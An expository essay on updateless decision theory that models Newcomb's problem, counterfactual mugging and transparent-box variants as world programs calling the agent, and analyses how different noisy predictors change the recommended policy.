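# Imperfect Predictors in World Programs That Call the Agent

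## Newcomb's problem as a program, and what "90 percent accurate" leaves open

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The agent knows that a predictor with an excellent record has already forecast its choice, and that the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing.

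Two-boxers point out that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box now holds. One-boxers point out that people who take one box tend to leave with a million. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they cause, supports taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory supports taking one, because it ranks acts by the outcomes an agent would expect on learning that it had performed them.

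A different approach developed on the web forum LessWrong from 2009. It represents the whole situation, including the predictor, as a computer program that calls the agent's code. If the predictor also runs the agent's code, its forecast is never wrong and the problem becomes easy to solve. If the predictor is right only most of the time, say 90 percent, the program also has to specify how the errors occur. There are several ways to do this, and what the agent should do can depend on which one is used, even when the predictor is 90 percent accurate in all of them.

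### Wei Dai's framework

The framework comes from *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string Y as its choice. The agent program S is thus a function from inputs to outputs. Telling the algorithm to run S doesn't help it choose Y, because the question is what S should be.

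Suppose that S, on input X, returns Y instead of Z. Every program that runs S on X then receives Y at that step, and one can trace the difference through the rest of the run. Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this kind. Such a world program describes the whole decision problem, may call S, and ends in a payoff. An agent is usually unsure which program its universe matches, so Dai gives it a list of programs, P1, P2, P3, ..., and preferences over how they all run. If what the agent wants from one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, these preferences reduce to a weight on each program and a utility for each way it could run. For each possible output, S forms a probability distribution over the resulting runs, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility.

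S never revises the weights in light of X. It can ignore world programs that never call it on X and do not depend on its output in any other way, because they add the same amount to every option. The others keep their initial weights, which is why people came to call the theory "updateless". *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), an explainer by a forum newcomer called AlephNeil, reduces the theory to one instruction: choose the action, or the probability distribution over actions, that maximises unconditional expected utility.

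A world program can depend on S in two ways. It can run S itself (an exact call), or it can run a different program, S′, that always gives the same output as S on the same input. Dai also allows for partial relations, such as an S′ that returns only the first bit of S's output or one that agrees with S on only some inputs. The relation between S and S′ is one of logical dependence, meaning that S's output determines, or at least bears on, what S′ returns, even though neither program calls the other.

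Tracing an exact call is mechanical, but spotting logical dependence can be as hard as any problem in mathematics, and no real agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Dai regarded reasoning under this uncertainty as an open problem. To develop the theory anyway, he assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies beliefs about the likely consequences of each output.

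McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, makes it plain how little the formalism asks of this subroutine. It becomes a function M, which takes an input X, an output Y and a combined history E of all the world programs. M returns the probability of E if S were to return Y on X. The expected utility of an output is then

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over all histories E.

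The only requirements on M are that it is never negative and that its values add up to 1 for each pair of X and Y. McAllister notes that M need not even have full access to the code of the world programs. Anyone free to choose M can therefore make almost any option come out best. This freedom does little harm when the call is exact, because an M that departed from the trace would be plainly wrong, but with an imperfect predictor there may be no trace to check M against.

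### The exact predictor

Here is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that makes an exact call:

```
def P():
    prediction = S("two boxes")
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one-box" else 0
    choice = S("two boxes")
    if choice == "one-box":
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The program calls S twice on the same input, so if S is deterministic, both calls return the same output. If S returns "one-box", the second line fills the opaque box and the program pays $1,000,000. If S returns "two-box", the box stays empty and the program pays $1,000. So S should return "one-box".

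The two-boxer holds the contents of the opaque box fixed and compares the choices. In this program, that means letting the two calls to S return different answers. The payoff would then be $1,001,000 (both boxes, with the opaque one full) or $0 (the opaque box alone, and empty), but no deterministic S produces either result.

### From one output to a whole policy

In the 2009 version, S picks the best output for the input it has received. When Dai worked through examples, however, he often spoke of finding the best input-output function. He had assumed that picking outputs this way would produce the best function, but in February 2010 he reported an apparent counterexample.

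Omega, the usual name in this literature for a near-perfect predictor, copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its number and picks A or B without talking to the other. If the picks differ, each copy gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Copy 1 considers what its choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both copies get nothing either way. If it instead implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry both options seem to be worth $10, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

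Dai's repair, which he named UDT1.1, has S compare every policy, meaning every complete mapping from inputs to outputs. S finds the best policy and only then looks up what it prescribes for the input S received. (A policy may also give probabilities of outputs, if the agent can randomise.) The copying problem has four deterministic policies, two of which send the copies to different letters. Both copies run the same code, so they choose the same one of these two and collect their money. This is a small change in McAllister's notation, where M now takes a policy f and a history E instead of an input, an output and a history. From here on, "updateless reasoning" means this later version, which chooses the policy with the best expected payoff over the world programs, as weighted before any observation.

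*UDT1.01* (2024), the first post in a ten-part series on turning the theory into a workable algorithm, explains the failure in terms of games. The agent's selves in different situations are like players who share one utility function. They can still get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse than their best joint plan if each considers only its own move. Planning jointly requires a much larger search. Four situations with two actions each give 16 policies, and a predictor that can foresee the agent's behaviour in all four could attach a different payoff to each policy. The number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the length of the observation string.

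None of this affects the program above, where S receives a single input, so a policy is just an output. It matters when the agent sees something before choosing, for instance when both boxes are transparent.

### A function without a body

Dai's 2009 post already contains a predictor that might be imperfect, in his program for counterfactual mugging. In this problem, Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have given the $100 on heads. The program calls S directly in the heads branch, while in the tails branch it calls Omega_Predict(S, "heads") and adds the $10,000 if the result is "give $100".

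The post does not show the code of Omega_Predict. Dai writes that the agent must look inside the function and "try to figure out how accurate it is". He then assumes that, according to the mathematical intuition, choosing to pay makes Omega_Predict more likely to return "give $100" by a large enough margin. On that assumption, the agent pays.

This is reasonable in a post mainly about something else, but it leaves imperfect prediction entirely to a function with no body and a subroutine with no specification. The body might run S exactly and occasionally flip the answer. It might instead run a cruder copy of S, run a separate reasoner that studies S and sometimes gets it wrong, or consult a table of what similar agents did in the past. Any of these could be right 90 percent of the time. Whether the agent's choice makes a favourable prediction more likely, and by how much, depends on which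 one the function uses.

### Two numbers and a test

For the plain Newcomb problem, everything that matters about the missing body comes down to two numbers. Let q1 be the probability that the predictor predicts one-boxing, supposing that S one-boxes. Let q2 be the probability that it predicts one-boxing, supposing that S two-boxes. These are the predictor's response rates. A one-boxer gets $1,000,000 if the prediction was favourable and nothing otherwise, so

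value of one-boxing = q1 × 1,000,000.

A two-boxer gets $1,001,000 after a favourable prediction and $1,000 after an unfavourable one, so

value of two-boxing = q2 × 1,001,000 + (1 − q2) × 1,000 = q2 × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

One-boxing is better exactly when q1 − q2 is greater than 0.001. This difference, the response gap, measures how much the prediction depends on S's output. The threshold is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, assuming the agent values money linearly.

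An exact call has q1 = 1 and q2 = 0, the largest possible gap. If a predictor is instead right with probability R whichever choice S makes, then q1 = R and q2 = 1 − R. The gap is 2R − 1, and one-boxing is worth more whenever R is above 0.5005. At R = 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

The margin is wide, but besides the 90 percent figure, the calculation assumed that the prediction would have been different nine times in ten if S had chosen differently.

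Accuracy, meaning how often predictions match choices, depends on the agents as well as the predictor. Suppose 90 percent of past players one-boxed, and the predictor writes down "one-box" every time without examining anyone. It has been right 90 percent of the time, but q1 and q2 are both 1, so the gap is zero, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 while one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. Separate success rates for one-boxers and two-boxers would expose this predictor, but they would not determine the gap in general, because the predictor may be responding to some other difference between the two groups.

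The smoking lesion is a standard example of the difficulty. In this imaginary case smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often than other people. AlephNeil remarks in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* that a tree diagram of the case looks at first sight just like Newcomb's problem with a probabilistic predictor. But the correlations have different sources. Newcomb's predictor inspects S without changing it, whereas the lesion interferes with the choice, as if somebody had written part of S before the agent could decide what S should be. An updateless agent chooses S as if none of it were already written, so it ignores the correlation and smokes. In terms of response rates, the lesion is equally probable whichever output we suppose S has, so the gap is zero however strong the observed correlation is.

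One reader who otherwise praised the explainer replied that reframing the smoking lesion to get the correct answer seemed like cheating. The objection has some merit, because the frequencies alone do not determine which diagram is right. Anyone drawing the diagram must also rely on a view about how the correlation arises.

The same holds for q1 and q2, which are suppositions about what would accompany each output of S. In McAllister's notation, q1 is the total probability that M gives to histories with a favourable prediction when S's output is "one-box", and q2 is the same total when the output is "two-box". The subroutine that Dai left unexplained computes both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about functional decision theory, a later relative of Dai's theory developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He observes that spelling out the theory's advice in detail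 requires specifying how to compute the probability of outcomes on the supposition that the theory recommends a given act, including an act that it does not in fact recommend. Such suppositions are called logical counterfactuals.

### Who supplies the world program?

A dispute over this came up early, in the comments on Gary Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, draws the situation as a causal graph and treats the agent's choice as fixing the result of every computation that depends on the agent's own. Drescher had asked what "depends" means, and his post quotes Yudkowsky's answer. A computation D depends on C if supposing different outputs for C sometimes lets one infer something new about D's output. In the "nice" form, each possible output of C tells one exactly what D returns. In other cases, Yudkowsky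 wrote, one might fall back on probability distributions over D. An imperfect predictor is one of these other cases, and q1 and q2 specify such distributions.

Drescher's own example had transparent boxes, an infallible simulator of the agent, and a module that checked whether some remote digit of pi was zero. The large box was full if exactly one of the simulator and the module gave a positive result. An agent that sees the money can infer the digit from its own choice, and on the quoted definition its choice would count as controlling a digit of pi. Dai responded with a world program that used S both for the choice and inside the prediction, again through a call to Omega_Predict. Drescher found it very elegant but thought the trick was in the rules for setting up the program. Anyone who writes the same S in both places has already asserted that the prediction depends on the choice, and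 a decision theory is supposed to work that out.

To press the point, Drescher wrote a rival program that gives the predictor a constant, S1, where Dai's program has S. A companion program uses another constant, S2, for which the prediction comes out the other way. If S1 is the same as S, the rival matches Dai's program in its physical layout and in the payout for whatever S really does. But if S's output were different, the prediction would change in Dai's program and stay the same in Drescher's, so in Drescher's taking both boxes gains $1,000, as a causal decision theorist would claim. Drescher agreed that Dai's version was correct, but he wanted to know what principle picked it out.

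Dai answered that S was a fixed piece of code, the agent itself. A real AI, he said, would care about all possible world programs and use its input to find the ones that call it. In toy problems, one assumes that Omega has given the agent good reason to trust the stated structure. Another commenter held that the world program is part of the problem, not the analysis, and that it is just as tricky to state in English as in code. If two translations give different results for some combination of inputs, the commenter argued, then the problem was underspecified. Drescher replied that the physical situation was fully specified but its counterfactual consequences remained open. Finding these is the main job of a decision theory, he argued, so the solution was underspecified, not the problem. The commenter later objected that the two programs were not equivalent, since Omega in the rival program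 could be simulating somebody other than the player.

For an exact predictor, the commenter seems to be right. By stipulation, the predictor simulates this very agent, so a program that simulates a constant instead changes the story. But "right 90 percent of the time" doesn't specify what the predictor simulates. In the ordinary opaque-box problem with an S that two-boxes, two different programs can each be right about S 90 percent of the time. One runs S exactly and reverses the result one time in ten, so q1 = 0.9 and q2 = 0.1. The other follows Drescher's pattern, with weight 0.1 on a constant that one-boxes and weight 0.9 on a constant that two-boxes, so q1 and q2 are both 0.1. The expected payoff of two-boxing is $799,000 lower than that of one-boxing under the first program and $1,000 higher under the second.

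So by the commenter's own criterion, the problem is underspecified until someone picks a program. *UDT1.01* makes a similar but broader complaint that updateless reasoning takes in a huge amount of data about its environment through the problem description, with no account of where the data came from. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, the answer depends on the response gap, which the problem description supplies through the body of Omega_Predict.

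## A predictor that runs the agent exactly and then errs at random

The simplest way to write the missing body of Omega_Predict is to run S exactly, as the world program did for the infallible predictor, and then add a random error that sometimes changes the result. The error is independent of S. This kind of error is injected noise. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) mentions a physical version in which the predictor simulates the player very accurately, but a careless assistant makes random mistakes when filling the boxes.

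### Four noisy programs

Noise can enter at several points, and all of the programs below can be described as "90 percent accurate". They share some helper functions. `payoff` fills the opaque box according to the prediction and returns the player's winnings, `other` swaps "one-box" and "two-box", and `chance(x)` returns true with probability x.

```
def payoff(prediction, act):
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one-box" else 0
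    return opaque if act == "one-box" else opaque + 1000

def flip():
    prediction = S("two boxes")
    if chance(0.1):
        prediction = other(prediction)
    return payoff(prediction, S("two boxes"))

def guess():
    if chance(0.8):
        prediction = S("two boxes")
    else:
        prediction = "one-box" if chance(0.5) else "two-box"
    return payoff(prediction, S("two boxes"))

def lenient():
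    prediction = S("two boxes")
    if prediction == "two-box" and chance(0.2):
        prediction = "one-box"
    return payoff(prediction, S("two boxes"))

def slip():
    prediction = S("two boxes")
    act = S("two boxes")
    if chance(0.1):
        act = other(act)
    return payoff(prediction, act)
```

The predictor in `flip` computes the right answer and then reverses it one time in ten. This gives the same payoffs as in the previous section, $900,000 if S always one-boxes and $101,000 if S always two-boxes.

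In `guess`, the predictor runs S only 80 percent of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Half the tosses are right, so the accuracy is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 for either choice, and the payoffs are again $900,000 and $101,000. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses the same construction for a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time (CDT is causal decision theory). A coin toss decides whether that predictor simulates the agent or fills the box at random. One-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

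The predictor in `lenient` never misjudges a one-boxer but mistakes 20 percent of two-boxers for one-boxers. One-boxing always pays $1,000,000, and two-boxing pays an average of 0.2 × 1,001,000 + 0.8 × 1,000 = $201,000. The predictor's overall accuracy depends on the share of players who one-box. It is 90 percent if half of them do and 85 percent if a quarter do. Neal cites a 1975 complaint by the philosopher Isaac Levi that high overall accuracy need not mean high accuracy for each choice, which leaves the problem without a definite answer. Neal's version avoids this by requiring the same accuracy for both choices.

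Neal also discusses an experiment with unequal rates, which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choices, though no such program existed. Box A held a certain 20 points. They said that 92 percent of earlier participants who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both boxes. If we treat those percentages as response rates, one-boxing had an expected value of 230 points and two-boxing 62.5. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box.

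In `slip`, the predictor is always right about S, but the agent's hand does the opposite of what S chose 10 percent of the time, so the prediction matches the act 90 percent of the time. If S one-boxes, the opaque box is always full and a slip adds $1,000, so the average is 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = $1,000,100. If S two-boxes, the opaque box is always empty and a slip loses the $1,000, so the average is $900. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses an older case that separates choice from act, Bas van Fraassen's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners expect to choose alike but either may fail to carry out his choice.

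| Program | q1 | q2 | S always one-boxes | S always two-boxes | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `flip` | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| `guess` | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| `lenient` | 1 | 0.2 | $1,000,000 | $201,000 | $799,000 |
| `slip` | 1 | 0 | $1,000,100 | $900 | $999,200 |

### Why the advice is the same

Updateless reasoning recommends one-boxing in every row because the response gap is far above the threshold. Compared with `flip`, `lenient` raises both rates by 0.1, so every player gets $100,000 more on average, but the gain from one-boxing stays the same.

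The same $799,000 appears three times because the gap is 0.8 each time. When half the players one-box, a predictor's accuracy is the average of q1 and 1 − q2, which equals (1 + gap)/2. If all the errors are injected noise in the prediction, 90 percent accuracy in an evenly split population therefore always means a gap of 0.8, however the errors are divided between one-boxers and two-boxers.

This rule does not apply to `slip` because its errors come after the prediction. S completely controls the contents of the opaque box, so the gap is 1. S has less control over the transparent box, since choosing to two-box only raises the probability of taking it from 0.1 to 0.9. That increase is worth $800, so the gain from one-boxing is $1,000,000 − $800 = $999,200.

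If half the players had an S that one-boxes, an observer who saw only predictions and acts could not tell `slip` from `flip`. In both cases, 90 percent of the people who physically take one box find it full, and so do 10 percent of the people who take both.

Under `flip`, one-boxing pays more on average at any accuracy above 50.05 percent, so the predictor must be nearly random before the advice changes. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. Neal doubts that they would, and at that accuracy `flip` pays an average of $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing.

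The threshold is higher when the prizes are closer in value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) puts $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one, which raises the required accuracy to 55 percent. Their agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, it one-boxed when the accuracy was above 55 percent and two-boxed when it was below.

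### Running S a different number of times

`flip` always runs S twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. `guess` runs S twice with probability 0.8 and once with probability 0.2, or 1.8 times on average. This difference doesn't matter to an agent choosing a policy, because the agent multiplies the probability of each history by its final payoff and adds the results, regardless of how many calls each history contains. The number of calls would matter to an agent that wondered whether it was the simulated run.

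The two programs also predict one-boxing with the same probability when the agent randomises. Suppose S one-boxes with probability p. Then `flip` predicts one-boxing with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), and `guess` with probability 0.8p + 0.2 × 0.5. Both equal 0.8p + 0.1. Cooper and colleagues call such a rule a dependence function, F(p), because it gives the behaviour of another part of the world as a function of the agent's policy. Since `flip` and `guess` have the same F(p), each policy earns the same under both.

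Aryal and colleagues write the general form for a predictor of accuracy α as p(2α − 1) + 0.5(2 − 2α). One can read this as a predictor that runs the agent with probability 2α − 1 and tosses a coin otherwise. At α = 0.9, the formula again gives 0.8p + 0.1. Cooper and colleagues get the same expression without a predictor, in an example where a prisoner takes medication before choosing. With probability 0.2 the drug makes her choose at random, and otherwise it has no effect, so a prisoner who would have cooperated with probability p cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1.

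### Putting chance into deterministic programs

Dai's world programs are deterministic, so `chance` has no place in them as it stands. One remedy is to give the program an argument that fixes the random events in advance:

```
def P(n):
    prediction = S("two boxes")
    if n == 0:
        prediction = other(prediction)
    return payoff(prediction, S("two boxes"))
```

If n runs from 0 to 9 with equal weight, the prediction is wrong for one value in ten, and S should maximise the average payoff over all ten. *Towards a New Decision Theory* has an example with this structure. S must state the probability that each ball drawn from an urn is red, and an argument n fixes the order of the draws. S sees the earlier draws but not n. The Newcomb program must also hide n, since an S that knew n was 0 could exploit the error.

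The alternative is a weighted set of programs that take no random argument. A program with an exact predictor gets weight 0.9, and a program whose predictor always reverses the answer gets weight 0.1. Dai handles the coin in counterfactual mugging similarly, giving weight 0.5 each to the runs of P on "heads" and on "tails".

The two methods differ only in form, because fixing n turns P(n) into a program with no arguments. *Controlling Constant Programs*, a 2010 forum post, argues that an updateless agent always controls such programs, whose output depends only on their code. Its example is Vladimir Slepnev's version of the exact-predictor program, a function `world()` that takes no input.

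With the exact predictor, which has weight 0.9, one-boxing gains $999,000 over two-boxing. With the reversing predictor, which has weight 0.1, it loses $1,001,000, because a one-boxer finds the box empty and a two-boxer finds it full. The weighted total is 0.9 × 999,000 − 0.1 × 1,001,000 = $799,000. `guess` splits into an exact predictor with weight 0.8 and two predictors that ignore S, with weight 0.1 each, one always forecasting "one-box" and the other always "two-box". One-boxing loses $1,000 against either of these, so the total is again 0.8 × 999,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 = $799,000.

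So an agent facing `flip` or `guess` gives weight to some programs in which it would do better by two-boxing. It one-boxes because it has to use the same output in every program it gives weight to. If it could see the noise before choosing, the problem would be harder.

### When errors cluster

Injected noise makes the predictor err at the same rate for every agent, however the agent reasons and whatever input it has received. `lenient` lets the error rate depend on S's output, but on nothing else about S. Neal explicitly states a similar requirement for human players. Given the player's choice, nothing else the player knows should change the probability that the prediction is correct, including private facts, such as having hated a course on decision theory, and the progress of the player's deliberation.

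Neal points out that when a predictor is 90 percent accurate, a player might belong to some unusual group, less than 10 percent of the population, to which the general figure does not apply. It is harder for a player to believe they belong to a special 0.01 percent when the predictor is 99.99 percent accurate.

Suppose, for instance, that the coin tosses in `guess` don't occur at random. The predictor predicts impulsive players perfectly but can't predict players who reason about the problem at length, so it tosses a coin for them. If reasoners make up 20 percent of the population and half of each group one-boxes, the predictor's record is the same as before, with 90 percent accuracy for both choices. But an S that carries out updateless reasoning is clearly a reasoner, so its q1 and q2 are both 0.5. One-boxing is therefore worth $500,000 to this S, and two-boxing is worth $501,000.

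A predictor that is always right about 90 percent of players and always wrong about the reasoners who make up the rest is also 90 percent accurate. With this predictor, a reasoner who one-boxes gets nothing, and one who two-boxes gets $1,001,000.

Suspicion of belonging to such a group is often not enough to change S's decision. Let c be the probability that S is in the exceptional group, and let the predictor be perfect for everyone else. If it tosses a coin for the exceptional group, the gap is 1 − c, and S should two-box only if c is above 0.999. If it is always wrong about them, the gap is 1 − 2c, and a probability of just over one half is enough for S to two-box. The 90 percent figure alone doesn't determine c or how the predictor treats the exceptions.

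If the predictor's errors depend on the input to S, the policy should depend on it too. Suppose the predictor runs S correctly on most days but tosses a coin whenever the player has a headache. S receives the headache as part of its input, so it should two-box with a headache and one-box without one. If the errors don't depend on the input, S can't exploit them this way.

### An assumption that a real predictor would have to earn

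Injecting noise is attractive because it keeps the exact call, so the mathematical intuition subroutine has nothing to estimate. The error rates then give q1 and q2 directly.

A program can produce the same average payoffs without calling the agent. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) models a predictor that is right 80 percent of the time by drawing the prediction and the choice independently at random, then keeping only the cases in which a separate "correctness" variable is true. With prizes of $10 and $1, one-boxing averages $8 and two-boxing $3, as under `flip` with 80 percent accuracy. But this program represents only the correlation between predictions and choices, while `flip` also shows that the correlation comes from the call to S. The same filtering method could represent the correlation in the smoking lesion, which the updateless agent ignores.

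For some agents, the call could be literal. Neal observes that if the players were AIs running on ordinary digital computers in an artificial environment, a predictor could predict a player perfectly by copying it and running the copy faster. He regards this as a different problem from the standard one about human beings. An unreliable assistant could still spoil the prediction afterwards, and `flip` would describe that situation well.

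Most fallible predictors make mistakes because they never ran the agent. Writing such a predictor as an exact call plus noise assumes the dependence on S that the predictor was supposed to achieve. In the simulations by Aryal and colleagues, for example, the agent's model already includes the reward table and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent has nothing to learn about either. Its success confirms that it chose the best policy for the stated dependence, which is much easier than discovering whether a given predictor has that dependence. Cooper and colleagues note that even the policy a causal decision theorist would commit to beforehand can depend on the method of prediction. If the predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist planning at any later time would still favour two-boxing.

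Neal works out how a predictor with ordinary means could become accurate. The predictor sorts people into categories and estimates how often people in each category one-box. Asking people what they would do isn't reliable enough, so the predictor has to use faked evidence of its past success to convince a sample of them that they are facing the real problem.

In one of his examples, 80 percent of the population belongs to a category in which 5 percent one-box, and the other 20 percent to a category in which 55 percent do. A predictor that forecasts the majority choice in each category is right about 73.3 percent of one-boxers and 89.4 percent of two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, the predictor has to randomise, forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 percent of the larger one. It is then right about 77 percent of each group.

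This predictor injects noise into a forecast about a category but never runs S. If we wrote it as `flip` with an error rate of 23 percent, one-boxing would be worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000. But if a player's category and its statistics would be the same whichever choice the player made, the response gap is zero and two-boxing is better by $1,000. Neal therefore recommends taking both boxes when the predictor uses categories, and one box when it simulates the player's thoughts almost perfectly.

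## A noisy predictor when the agent observes something first

In the noisy programs above, the predictor and the real situation both ran S on the same input, "two boxes". In many decision problems, the agent observes something before it chooses, such as how a coin landed or what a box contains. The predictor still has to run S on some input, and the world program must specify which one, a choice that can matter as much as the error rate.

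### Counterfactual mugging with an error rate

In the counterfactual mugging of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Omega asks for $100 on heads and rewards a predicted payer with $10,000 on tails. Suppose we fill in the missing body of Omega_Predict with an exact call that goes wrong with probability 1 − R:

```
def mugging(coin):
    if coin == "heads":
        return -100 if S("heads") == "pay" else 0
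    prediction = S("heads")
    if chance(1 - R):
        prediction = "refuse" if prediction == "pay" else "pay"
    return 10000 if prediction == "pay" else 0
```

(Dai's version also gives the agent $100 to start with, which adds the same amount to every policy.) The coin is fair, so

value of paying = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × R × 10,000 = 5,000R − 50

value of refusing = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − R) × 10,000 = 5,000(1 − R).

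Paying is better when R exceeds 0.505. At R = 0.9, paying is worth $4,450 and refusing $500. As in Newcomb's problem, the response gap has to exceed the ratio of the small sum to the large one. Here the gap is 2R − 1 and the ratio is 0.01.

The agent has already seen heads when it is asked for the money. If it updates on this, it compares losing $100 with losing nothing, so it refuses however accurate Omega is. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, discussed a version with a million-dollar prize in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. She pointed out that agents following classical decision theories would commit to paying beforehand if they could, but those theories include no mechanism for doing so. An updateless S doesn't need one, because it still counts the tails run, where the prediction depends on S("heads").

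The dilemma exists only because, when the coin lands tails, the predictor runs S on `"heads"`. If the programmer had written `S("tails")` there instead, S could return "pay" on tails, when the agent isn't charged, and "refuse" on heads. At R = 0.9 that policy averages $4,500 and never costs the agent anything.

### Transparent boxes

Now make the opaque box in Newcomb's problem transparent, so that S receives "full" or "empty" before it chooses. The predictor can't simply run S on whatever the agent is going to see, because what the agent sees depends on the prediction. It has to assume an input. In the program below, `asked` is that input, and the prediction is then reversed one time in ten:

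```
def transparent(asked):
    prediction = S(asked)
    if chance(0.1):
        prediction = other(prediction)
    seen = "full" if prediction == "one-box" else "empty"
    return payoff(prediction, S(seen))
```

There are four deterministic policies, and their average payoffs depend heavily on `asked`.

| S on "full" | S on "empty" | Payoff if the predictor calls S("full") | Payoff if it calls S("empty") | Prediction matches choice |
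|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | one-box | $900,000 | $900,000 | 90% |
| one-box | two-box | $900,100 | $100,900 | 100% |
| two-box | one-box | $100,100 | $900,900 | 0% |
| two-box | two-box | $101,000 | $101,000 | 90% |

If the predictor calls S("full"), an S that one-boxes on "full" sees a full box 90% of the time and gets $1,000,000. The other 10% of the time the box is empty, and S can take the other $1,000 at no loss because the predictor never calls S("empty"). The best policy is therefore to one-box on "full" and two-box on "empty", which has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $900,100.

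If the predictor calls S("empty"), the best policy is reversed. S should one-box on "empty", because that answer usually leads the predictor to fill the box, and take both boxes when it sees the money. This earns 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 0 = $900,900 on average. One time in ten, the agent sees an empty box, takes only that box and gets nothing.

In the last column, the prediction always matches the choice under the best policy for the first predictor and never matches it under the best policy for the second, even though the injected error is 10 percent in both cases. This happens because the box displays the prediction. A full box means "one-boxing predicted" and an empty one means "two-boxing predicted", so the first policy does what was predicted and the second does the opposite. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can't have a perfect model of itself for the same reason, since anyone told a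 prediction of their own behaviour may respond by doing the opposite. If an agent always does this, a predictor that shows it the forecast will be wrong however good the simulation is.

So "90 percent accurate" is not enough to describe this predictor. It gets S's answer to `asked` right at a fixed rate, but how often it forecasts the actual choice depends on both the program and the policy. An observer who counted matches could report 0, 90 or 100 percent for the same predictor.

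For both predictors, the best policy beats always taking both boxes as long as the error rate is below about 49.975 percent, so updateless reasoning needs a predictor only slightly better than chance. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls functional decision theory's recommendation for transparent boxes "insane". The objection is understandable, because the agent can already see the money, and leaving $1,000 behind doesn't change what is in either box. The table doesn't refute the objection, because it compares policies, while Schwarz is objecting to the act of an agent who already knows what is there. It does show that an agent that always takes what it sees averages $101,000 against either predictor, less than the best policy does.

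### Seeing the error coming

An agent might instead observe the noise. Go back to the opaque box, and suppose that the agent learns before choosing whether the predictor will make its mistake, and that the predictor passes S the same information:

```
def visible():
    error = chance(0.1)
    seen = "error" if error else "no error"
    prediction = S(seen)
    if error:
        prediction = other(prediction)
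    return payoff(prediction, S(seen))
```

On "no error" the predictor is exact, so S should one-box and collect $1,000,000. On "error" the predictor reverses S's answer, so S finds an empty box if it one-boxes and collects $1,001,000 if it two-boxes. The best policy is therefore to one-box on "no error" and two-box on "error", which earns 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = $1,000,100 on average. That is $100 more than S could earn with an exact predictor, and $100,100 more than the best policy earns under `flip`, where the same noise is hidden from S.

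This result depends on the predictor calling S with the same warning the agent sees. Suppose the agent sees whether there is an error, but the predictor always calls S("no error"). The same policy is still the best one, but when an error occurs, the predictor reverses the answer "one-box" and leaves the box empty, so the agent takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. The average falls to $900,100 solely because the predictor passes a different string to S, since the agent's information, the error rate and the policy are unchanged.

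### Observations that an exact predictor rules out

The transparent problem is harder to interpret without noise. If an exact predictor calls S("full") and S two-boxes on that input, the agent never sees a full box. The predictor still bases its forecast on what the agent does when it sees one, and it isn't obvious what that could mean.

Chris Leong discussed the puzzle in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018), using Parfit's Hitchhiker. A driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and gives it a lift only if the driver predicts that it will pay on reaching town. Leong sets the loss from being left behind at 1,000,000 and the price of the lift at 50. An agent that never pays never gets a lift from a perfect driver. If we suppose that this agent is in town anyway, we contradict the problem's description, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, including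 that the agent pays.

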